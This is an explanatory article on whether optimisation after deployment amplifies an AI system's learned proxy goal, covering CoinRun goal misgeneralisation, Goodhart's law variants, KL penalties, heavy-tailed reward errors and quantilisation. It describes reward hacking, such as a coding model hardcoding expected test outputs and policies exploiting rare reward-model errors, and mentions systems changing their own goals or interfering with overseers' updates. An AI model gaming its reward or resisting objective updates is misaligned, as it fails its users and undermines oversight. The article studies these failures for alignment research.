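# Does optimisation after deployment amplify an AI system's learned proxy goal? Capability, self-improvement and successor-building

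## What is a learned proxy goal, and what counts as optimising it after deployment?

Engineers train most modern AI systems rather than programming them rule by rule. They pick a measure of good performance, such as the score in a game or a rating from human judges, and a training algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until the system does well on that measure. The result is a policy, which is a rule that turns observations into actions. The policy may do exactly what its designers hoped in every situation that came up during training and still do something else in a new one. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, have spent much of their effort on this problem.

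The *true goal* is what the designers or users want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *proxy* is a measure or concept that agrees with the true goal in familiar cases but can differ from it elsewhere. A *learned proxy goal* is a proxy that training has put into the model itself, so that the model's behaviour pursues it. Humans are the usual example. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but it produced people who care about food and love and sometimes decide against having children. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, but warn that the analogy will not survive close scrutiny.

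Optimisation continues after training ends. A deployed system may reason for longer, run as many copies, learn from its own results, change its own code or help to build the next model. If its goal was slightly wrong at release, this optimisation might take the system further from what people wanted. It might also expose the mistake or replace the goal with a new one, or the system might have no stable goal to amplify.

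### Two faults that look alike

One reason a system might competently do the wrong thing is that its designers rewarded the wrong thing. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests can write the expected outputs directly into the program, which then passes the tests without solving the problem. This is called *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the measured reward in a way that fails the intended task.

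The other explanation is that the reward was right but the model learned a different goal that happened to fit it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that earns reward for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, so the reward does not distinguish between them. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for the red objects. This is usually called *goal misgeneralisation*. Hubinger and colleagues use *outer alignment* for matching the reward to the designers' intentions, and *inner alignment* for matching the model's internal objective to the reward.

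In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish a badly specified reward from a misgeneralised goal by scoring the bad behaviour with the original training reward. If the designers specified the reward badly, the behaviour scores high. If the goal misgeneralised, it scores low, because the agent is pursuing something the reward function does not reward. A system can have both faults, in which case its learned goal is a proxy for a reward that is itself a proxy for what the designers wanted.

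Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute a failure in a new setting to a misgeneralised goal only if the model could pursue the intended goal there, or could with a little tuning, and its behaviour fits some other goal instead. In their main example, an agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. During training it shares the world with an expert bot that visits them correctly, and it learns to follow the bot. When the experimenters substitute a bot that takes the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows that one too and is penalised repeatedly, even though it can observe its past reward. When they instead flip its visual input upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure but not the pursuit of a wrong goal. Doing nothing usually earns 0 or 1, while competently pursuing the wrong goal earns much less, and most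 of the worry about capability and wrong goals starts from this difference.

### CoinRun

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which matched what the designers wanted. In every training level, though, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters then put coins in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

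Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and measured how often the trained agent got the coin. It did so in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins. A comparison policy that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got the coin 55.50% of the time, because most of the coins lay in the way. The authors think it plausible that the remaining 3.63 percentage points come from better survival rather than any interest in coins. In one episode they show, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. The paper was written to advertise a proprietary fix from their own company, but these figures are for the ordinary agent and don't depend on the fix.

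To test whether the agent had learned to "go right" or to "go to the wall at the end", Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It went through all 114 times it reached one, which favours "go right". Training also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and which the policy learns from. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. A single training run therefore produced two different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Which proxy gets amplified depends on which component selects the actions. If someone later added a planner that searched for high critic values, the agent would presumably stop at the wall, while the policy alone would continue through it.

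Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. This fix was easy because the experimenters knew which two features to separate, but in a complicated task nobody may know that. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the true goal when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it uses simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback along the way. In another of their games, the agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Agents trained in levels with many chests and few keys still collected every key they could find in levels with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

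### Counting optimisation

"Stronger optimisation" needs a unit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed one. Take a preference ordering over outcomes and a baseline that gives the chance of each outcome when nobody is optimising. Find the share of the baseline that is at least as good as the outcome the system achieved. Then

optimisation power in bits = −log2(share of outcomes at least as good).

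Each extra bit of optimisation halves the share of unoptimised tries that would match the result. The LessWrong page *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, gives the example of a result that only one unoptimised try in a million would match, which comes to log2(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

The number of bits depends on how outcomes are ranked. An agent that presses buttons at random would rarely reach the right-hand wall of a CoinRun level, so the trained agent exerts many bits of optimisation towards "far right" but hardly any towards "coin". An outcome that is one in a million by the proxy goal can be ordinary by the true goal. The baseline matters as much as the ranking. The measures reviewed in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) all start from a default distribution that the analyst has to supply. The count also ignores effort, so a lucky guess and a year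 of searching get the same number if they hit the same target. Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to calculate exact values for most real problems.

Language models offer a case where the calculation does work. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to the same question, a scoring function rates them, and the user sees only the top one. The natural unit here is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; in this case it compares the answers after selection with the model's ordinary answers. The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Let u be the fraction of the model's ordinary answers that score no higher than a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has u below some level t only if all n do, which has probability t^n, so the winner's u has density n·u^(n−1)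 where an ordinary answer's has density 1. The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of that ratio: log n + (n−1) times the average of log u. For winners the average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

With n = 10, this gives 2.303 − 0.900 = 1.40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 2.02 bits. With n = 1,000, it gives 6.908 − 0.999 = 5.91 nats, or 8.52 bits. Taking a hundred times as many samples therefore multiplies the divergence by a little over four, and at these sizes each doubling of n adds only about one bit. Reaching 19.9 bits would take about 2.7 million answers to a single question, so best-of-n experiments cover only the mild end of the range. Yudkowsky's measure gives a slightly different figure of about 10 bits for n = 1,000, because the best of 1,000 answers typically falls around the top thousandth.

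Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which is a divergence of log 2, or one bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The derivation above assumes that answers practically never repeat, which is nearly true for long texts. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so with n = 1,000 and no answer more likely than one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.002 nats.

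KL divergence measures distance and not direction. A policy can move a long way from its starting point without getting better at anything.

### Selected for a goal, or searching for it

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what an object has been optimised to do from what the object itself optimises for. A bottle cap, for example, has been optimised to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't optimise for anything itself. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. If training produces such a system, they call it a mesa-optimiser. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, is an optimiser in this sense, and so is a chess program that examines thousands of sequences of moves. A network that has learned useful behaviour but does no such search is not an optimiser.

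The argument that more power amplifies a wrong goal applies differently to systems that search and systems that only have learned habits. With more computing time, a searching system examines more candidates and finds ones that score higher on its internal objective. If that objective is a proxy, the extra search optimises the proxy further. More time makes little difference to a system of habits. The CoinRun agent is a feedforward network, which maps each screen to an action in one pass, so it would just keep jumping if left at the wall for an hour. Pushing such a system further towards its proxy requires selection by an outside process, through more training or a filter on its outputs. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal. CoinRun is therefore good evidence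 that learned proxy goals exist, but not that more computing time strengthens them.

Many systems fall between the bottle cap and the chess program. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, gives the examples of thermostats, plants and guided missiles, which use feedback to steer towards a result without comparing alternatives. He calls this control, as opposed to selection, where a process can try many options and keep the best. Bits are fairly well defined for selection because the options can be counted. A controller takes only one path, so counting its bits means deciding what else might have happened. The most powerful controllers that people know how to build also contain a search, which picks whatever scores best in the system's own model of the world, though the consequences occur in the real world. The pseudonymous forum writer DragonGod (2023), in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs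 Amortised Optimisation"*, makes a similar distinction between computing a best answer on the spot and evaluating a function learned earlier, and treats these as the ends of a spectrum, with people somewhere in the middle.

It is unclear how far today's language models search for ways to achieve a coherent goal. A model that writes out several plans and compares them is doing some search, but it may be searching for whatever satisfies a loose collection of learned preferences. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* uses "motivation" so broadly that a tendency to close every open bracket in code would count, and it warns against reading a coherent long-term goal into the word. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* leaves open whether later stages of training give a model any goals beyond producing plausible text and the goals of the assistant character it simulates. *Clarifying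 the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that two models can cheat on the same training tasks in the same way, one because it seeks reward and the other because it has learned narrow habits tuned to those tasks. If scaled up, the reward-seeker has reason to find new routes to reward as they become available, while the other model would probably keep doing what worked before.

### Where the power comes from after deployment

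Some kinds of added power make a system pursue the same goal harder, while others can change the goal. The learned goal here means whatever the system pursues in its behaviour, so a change to its stored notes can count as a change of goal even when all its weights stay fixed.

| Source of power | What it adds | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | More steps and candidate plans before acting | Mostly just pursued; long deliberation may revise it |
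| More samples | A choice among several outputs | Unchanged, but the scorer's measure decides which output wins |
| Tools | Actions with a wider reach | Just pursued |
| More copies | More work in parallel | Just pursued, unless the copies influence one another |
| Memory | Notes and lessons from earlier tasks | Can change |
| Further training | New weights | Can change |
| New models | A different network | Set afresh, possibly to something similar |

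For the row on samples, the goal being optimised depends on how the answers are scored. If an outside scorer picks the best of 1,000 answers, the selection favours answers that score highly, which may have little to do with the model's own learned goal. Much of the evidence on over-optimisation involves an outside scorer, so it applies to learned goals only to the extent that a model's internal standard behaves like an external scorer.

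*Self-modification* is a change that a system makes to its own weights, memory, tools, code or goal. A *successor* is a new model that an existing model helps to design, train or select. *Goal preservation* means that an agent's goal survives self-modification or reappears in a successor.

### What "amplify" can mean

*Amplification* covers a growing gap between proxy and true goal as optimisation power rises, and also a stronger or wider pursuit of the proxy. At least four separate claims go under the name:

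- The proxy score rises while the true value falls. This is the outcome people fear from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it.
- The system pursues the proxy more consistently. A CoinRun agent that used to get stuck in a tenth of its levels now reaches the right-hand wall in all of them.
- The proxy spreads to new situations, as if "go right" turned up in games that have no coins.
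- The system passes the proxy on to copies or successors.

Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others. An agent can become perfectly reliable at running to the right while collecting the same number of coins as before. A successor can inherit a harmless quirk that stays harmless. The true value can collapse in a single familiar setting without the proxy spreading to other settings.

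Three other results are possible: correction, replacement and inconsistency. Correction brings the learned goal closer to the true one. Shah and colleagues give a small example that shows amplification and correction in the same run. An agent earns reward for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. It learns continually, and its environment is never reset. At first it chops at random and rarely hits a tree. As it improves, its reward rises and the number of trees falls. It keeps chopping even when only one to three are left, until most of its worlds have no trees and its reward stays near zero for a long time. Eventually it learns to leave scarce trees alone, and their number recovers to between six and nine. The agent may simply not have finished learning when it overchopped, and its half-trained behaviour may not deserve to be called a goal of chopping as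 fast as possible. Either way, it recovered because it kept receiving a correct reward and the trees could grow back. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and had nothing left to learn from.

Replacement gives the system a goal that is neither the old proxy nor the true goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues for expecting this by analogy with humans. Much human motivation comes from culture rather than from selection in the ancestral environment, and something similar could happen to AI systems once they have better memory, continual learning, communication between copies and deliberate control over their own training. If the analogy holds, the proxy a model has at release may be a poor guide to what it pursues a year later.

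When an agent is inconsistent, its behaviour doesn't add up to the pursuit of any goal, including the proxy. The sphere-visiting agent with its view upside down is an extreme case. For milder cases, one candidate measure is *error-incoherence*, the share of a model's error that varies between repeated attempts rather than recurring. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten has no error-incoherence, while one that gives ten different wrong answers has a lot. The second model may be just as wrong on average, but its mistakes don't all change the world in the same direction.

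## When does stronger selection for a proxy stop helping the true goal?

When a system consistently pursues a proxy, optimising harder raises the proxy score, but the true value may rise, level off or fall. The outcome depends mostly on how the proxy differs from the true goal, and for a few simple kinds of error a short calculation is enough to determine it. These calculations treat the proxy as a fixed function that some process optimises, so they apply better to systems that search than to systems that act from habit.

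### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had listed in an earlier discussion. *Regressional* Goodhart comes from ordinary noise. The student with the best mark in a large class is probably both good and lucky that day, so her next mark will tend to be lower. Selecting on marks therefore selects for luck as well as knowledge, and the same is true of any inexact measure.

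*Extremal* Goodhart happens when a relationship that held in the ordinary range no longer holds outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a forecast of storm damage based on its readings would be too low for the worst storms.

In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. For example, a developer may use a model of wind speeds to choose a site, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind and the model no longer applies. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

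The "go right" goal learned in CoinRun looks most like the extremal variety, because going right reached the coin until the coin was moved. The adversarial variety becomes relevant when people choose among a model's outputs by some metric while the model pursues a different goal. The model can then exploit the metric to serve that goal, as the cobra breeders exploited the bounty.

### Independent noise

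In the simplest model, the proxy score is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is an error unrelated to it. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. V and X therefore each account for half of the score on average, so an answer with score u has an expected true value of u/2.

If we generate 1,000 answers and keep the one with the highest score U, we can expect its U to be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, since that is the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution. The standard deviation of U is √2, so the selected answer has an expected U of 4.58 and an expected true value V of half that, 2.29. Selecting directly on V would give an expected V of 3.24, so the noise removes about 30% of the benefit. Selection still helps a lot, and stronger selection helps more, with the best of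 a million answers having an expected V of about 3.44.

The same pattern holds for a noisier proxy. If the error has three times the standard deviation of the true value, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers still has an expected V of about 1.02. That figure keeps growing with the number of answers, so with this kind of error, stronger selection never stops helping.

### Heavy tails

That conclusion depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Fewer than 1% of the draws that exceed 4 standard deviations also exceed 5. If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x², extreme values are still rare, but 64% of the draws above 4 are also above 5.

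For a worked example, keep V standard normal and take a scorer that is perfectly accurate on 999 answers out of 1,000. On the remaining answer a fault adds an error of at least 1, and the chance that this error exceeds x is 1/x². The fault strikes at random, regardless of how good the answer is. Someone who checked 100 ordinary answers would have a 90% chance of finding no errors at all. But if a user accepts only answers above some minimum score, the results are these:

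| Lowest U accepted | Share of answers accepted | Share of accepted answers with the fault | Average V of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.7% | 2.35 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 11% | 3.01 |
| 4 | 0.011% | 72% | 1.66 |
| 10 | 0.001% | practically all | 0.21 |

Stronger selection raises the average true value, V, at first but eventually lowers it. An answer with a true value above 10 turns up about once in 10²³ tries, while an error that adds more than 10 points to the score turns up once in 100,000. Almost everything that scores above 10 is therefore a mediocre answer with a huge error. As the minimum score rises further, the average V falls back towards 0, where it started.

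Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens generally when the error is independent of V, its tail is heavy (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter. They call the effect *catastrophic Goodhart*. The name is a little misleading, because although the whole benefit of optimising disappears, average V can't fall below its starting value in this model. A higher V never makes it harder for an answer to pass the threshold, so accepted answers are on average at least as good as ordinary ones. Conversely, Kwa et al. prove that if the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, average V grows without limit as the threshold rises.

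El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out how strongly one can select for a proxy before it stops helping the true goal. They distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, where further optimisation becomes useless, from a *strong* one, where it becomes harmful. For a goal that lies between 0 and 1, the goal's average value levels off as selection gets stronger if the proxy's error is exponential (the borderline between light and heavy tails), but rises and then falls if the error follows a power law.

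The paper's suggested rule of thumb for the power-law case is based on the correlation between measure and goal among ordinary cases. At a correlation of 0.9, the strictest safe selection is about the top half. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Selection can be far stricter when errors are normally distributed. The paper's rough formula for that case allows selecting the top one in 50 billion at a correlation of 0.99. Because the limit depends so much on how errors are distributed, the correlation a designer measures in ordinary use is a poor guide to how hard anyone can safely optimise.

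### Penalising distance from the starting model

Developers usually train language-model assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model always has some error, so developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then aims to maximise

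E[U] − β · KL(new policy ‖ starting policy),

where β sets the price of distance. The hope is that a model that stays close to where it began can't exploit the reward model's errors very much.

With heavy-tailed errors this hope fails, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and that average can stay small while a few ratios become enormous. Suppose the model with the faulty scorer answers normally 99% of the time, and the other 1% of the time gives answers with errors above 1,000, which make up one in a billion of its ordinary outputs. If these errors average 2,000, the expected proxy score rises by 20 with no improvement in V. The KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, compared with 1.40 nats for picking the best of ten. Rarer, more extreme hacking produces even less divergence. If one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million, the expected score again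 rises by 20 without improving V, but the divergence is only about 0.0002 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model. If the true value V is light-tailed, its average can't change much at so small a divergence. Training with a strong KL penalty can therefore produce a model with a very high proxy score and no more true value than it had before.

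The penalty does suffice when V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. The average V of the best policy then grows without limit as β falls towards zero. If V and X are both standard normal, the best policy raises the mean of each by 1/β, at a KL divergence of 1/β² nats. The average V is therefore the square root of the KL divergence, so a divergence of 4 nats gives an average V of 2. If training could target V directly, the same divergence would give 2.83.

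The failure result concerns which policies exist, not which ones training finds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under the ordinary objective, reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, possibly along with the true utility V. They worry more about setups that cap the divergence or steer it to a fixed target. For example, a model might be able to adjust the quality of its answers, how often it hacks the reward and how severe each hack is. If the KL divergence is fixed, more severe hacks require the model to hack less often or give worse answers. Once the reward from hacking is large, the model loses less by giving worse answers.

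One could also clip the reward so that no answer can score above some limit. This removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new error. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading system with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for the size of very large gains or losses.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed scores. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked approximately normal. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the Pythia-based model's scores also looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would rate unusually highly. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by only about 0.02. These results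 are evidence for light tails, but a better search might find worse outliers, and both models are small and old by now.

Experiments with language models have found that true reward fell after prolonged optimisation, although light tails might suggest that optimisation is safe. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the true value.

Independence is a fragile assumption, and without it, making a proxy more accurate for only some answers can make it worse to optimise. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4, but only for answers with V between −1 and 1. All other answers are scored perfectly. This scorer is more accurate than one with the same error everywhere, and its errors still average zero at every level of V. Stronger selection would raise average V without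 limit if the error applied everywhere, but it doesn't in this example, because middling answers can still get a lucky boost and excellent ones can't. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average of V as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because answers near the top of the noisy band need slightly less luck to get a high score, but the gain from selection is limited in either case.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that dependence between the error and the goal can also do unlimited damage. In their construction, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst. Strong selection for the proxy favours cases with extreme errors, which occur mostly where the goal is worst, so the expected value of the goal falls towards minus infinity as selection strengthens.

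### Goals that leave something out

Error can also depend on the goal for a more ordinary reason, which is that resources are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but increasing any attribute uses up resources. The robot moves through the feasible states until it has maximised its objective.

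Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective, because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, so true utility is 16, and no attribute can go below zero. As the system shifts resources towards the two attributes in its objective, true utility rises to 20, with all four at 5. The objective is still only 10, so the system keeps shifting resources. It ends with about 7.07 units each of revenue and engagement quality and no diversity or well-being. The objective and true utility are then both about 14.14, which leaves true utility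 below its starting value of 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, which would increase its score. This result doesn't require the robot to be hostile, or even the measurements to be noisy.

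Reaching the minimum isn't necessarily terrible, but the loss has no limit under two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than any given level of utility. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall sufficiently low. Any fixed incomplete objective then leads to arbitrarily low utility, whichever optimisation algorithm the robot uses. The first condition tends to hold when attributes have diminishing returns, so that each further unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less true utility than the last.

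In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth raises two objections to these conditions. The first is that an attribute's minimum may not be low enough to do much harm. In his example, a person values happiness x plus beauty y, subject to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and an optimiser maximises happiness alone. It finishes with no beauty and a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each but a small gain for someone who started with 2. The second is that the condition rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can obviously fail even when utility has one.

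Neth proposes a replacement condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some attribute outside the proxy is currently above its minimum and any feasible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Combined with the theorem about minimums, this implies that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The condition seems to describe most situations that people care about reasonably well. For example, a department that counts publications might tolerate slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them, but not papers of no significance at all. Like the original theorem, though, the result describes only the end state, not how soon the decline begins. The model also fixes the set of feasible worlds in advance, so it can't represent an optimiser that discovers how to produce everything with fewer resources, which is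 a large part of what people want from AI.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same model to examine two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. Gains in the proxy are then also gains in true utility, but the robot must avoid disturbing a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective. With no assumptions about the robot, the safest policy is to turn it off immediately, since it might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can tell it to pursue whichever attributes currently give the most utility per unit of resource, and update the list as the world changes. They prove that this leads to steady improvement for a while, provided the robot doesn't change the world too quickly for the person to react and doesn't interfere with the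 updates.

Both provisos get harder to meet as optimisation power increases. Developers also cannot simply replace a learned proxy goal, because nobody wrote it. They would have to find out what it omits and then retrain the model.

### When to stop

If optimising a proxy helps at first and hurts later, an obvious response is to stop before it starts to hurt. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) calculate when to stop for agents in small, finite worlds. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in space, and the points for all available policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is frequency times reward, added up over all states and actions. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction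 in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction without leaving the shape.

Suppose an agent moves across a flat map, with the proxy pointing due east and the true reward pointing 60° north of east. In open ground, each step east adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. If the agent then reaches a wall running from north-west to south-east, the fastest way to keep increasing the proxy is to slide along the wall to the south-east. Each step along the wall still adds 0.71 to the proxy but now subtracts 0.26 from the true reward. The true reward falls because the wall has changed the agent's path, even though the proxy and the true reward still point in the same directions as before.

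Each new wall changes the path's direction and creates another risk that the true reward will decline. The proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, so later sections are riskier than earlier ones. A smaller angle between the proxy and true reward makes a decline less likely.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this. Let θ be the largest angle by which the proxy might be off. The agent should stop once the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, as projected onto the space of policies. On the map that length is 1, so with θ = 60° the threshold is 0.87. The gain drops to 0.71 at the wall, so the agent should stop there. If the designers knew that the proxy was off by at most 30°, the threshold would be 0.5 and the agent could safely continue.

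The rule gives up a lot of true reward because it is designed for the worst case. A proxy that is off by 60° could just as well be off to the south. In that case, each step along the wall would have added 0.97 to the true reward, and stopping forgoes that gain.

In experiments on grid worlds, random worlds and branching trees, covering 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these declines, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment. The results show that a wrong proxy often causes no decline even under full optimisation, but the rewards were randomly generated, so the 19.3% isn't an estimate for deployed systems.

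The method also needs a trustworthy value for θ, because the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger. Designers who can occasionally consult an expert about the true reward might estimate the angle, but for a learned proxy goal they would also have to identify the proxy's direction, which is hidden in the model's weights.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the optimisation itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a *quantiliser*, starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades that human professionals make. It ranks those actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random in proportion to its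 original probability.

Within the top share, each action becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets probability zero. So for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If human trades do $1 of damage to the market on average, the quantiliser's trades do at most $100 on average. If one human action in a million causes a disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's actions does. The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, which is unusual among guarantees in this area.

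A limit on the probability ratio also prevents the large average error that a KL penalty allows. The policy that gave answers with errors above 1,000 had a divergence of only 0.15 nats, but it made those answers 10 million times as likely as before. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can make an answer at most 100 times as likely. Since the faulty scorer's average error is 0.002 among ordinary answers, the quantiliser's average error is at most 0.2, compared with the 20 points that the KL-limited policy gained. The quantiliser's average true value in that example is about 2.6, because it selects strongly enough to improve the answers but not so strongly that faults dominate.

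Picking the best of 100 answers has the same worst-case factor of 100, because it can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. With two standard normals, though, the quantiliser's expected V is higher, at 1.88 against 1.77 for best-of-100. *When to use quantilization* credits Taylor with the general result that, for a given limit on the probability ratio, quantilising achieves the highest possible expected proxy score.

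The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution being safe on average. A hundredfold increase may be acceptable for a small risk but usually isn't for a moderate one. The system must also be able to sample faithfully from this distribution, including its rare actions, and must choose the whole plan at once. If it quantilises each step separately, the factors multiply, and ten choices at q = 0.01 could make a harmful sequence up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

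Quantilising limits a system's capability. As *Explained simply quantilizers* points out, the user can adjust the percentage to make the system more effective but riskier, or safer but less effective. At 1% (q = 0.01), the system gets about 6.6 bits of selection. If only one trusted action in a million would solve a problem, the quantiliser finds a solution at most once in 10,000 attempts, and it never finds one that the trusted distribution could not produce.

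## How accurate must a learned concept be to survive strong optimisation?

Developers would like to give a system a goal accurate enough for it to pursue as hard as it can, instead of limiting its optimisation. Researchers disagree about how accurate the goal must be. Some think a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal would produce a future with almost no value. Others think that machine learning already captures human concepts well, and that small mistakes in a goal would have only minor consequences.

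### The fragility of value

In 2009 Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile by removing one component from a description of what people want and asking which future would then look best. Without boredom, for instance, the best future might be a single perfect moment repeated again and again. Grace (2022) recounts this argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to dispute it. Garrabrant's 2018 post *Optimization Amplifies* makes the underlying point that errors too small to notice in ordinary use can decide the result when a strong process searches for the highest score. Similarly, in computer security, a bug that users hit by accident once in a billion sessions is serious if an attacker can trigger it every time.

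Grace objects that the boredom example only shows what happens when a component of value drops to zero. A model trained on many examples is more likely to get each component slightly wrong, and she doesn't know how to describe a slight error that would be catastrophic. She asks whether the disaster would come from a slightly different concept of justice, or from a little too much weight on satisfaction relative to joy.

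Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system can illustrate the difference between omitting attributes from an objective and giving them the wrong weight. When the objective left out two of the four attributes, true utility ended at 14.14 out of a possible 20. If the objective instead includes all four but gives two of them only 90% of their proper weight, full optimisation reaches a true utility of 19.97. With half the proper weight, it still reaches 18.97. Near the best allocation, moving a few resources from one attribute to another barely lowers true utility, so a maximiser with slightly wrong weights does almost as well as one with the right weights.

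A different small error does far more damage. Suppose the learned goal also gives some credit to fake engagement by bots, at 1% of the weight of a real attribute, and that the resources for one real unit can produce 1,000 fake ones. Resources spent on bots then earn ten times as much credit as those spent on anything else. The maximiser ends with about 0.98 units of each real attribute, so true utility is 3.92 instead of 20. If the training data contained no bots, this goal would have looked perfect during training.

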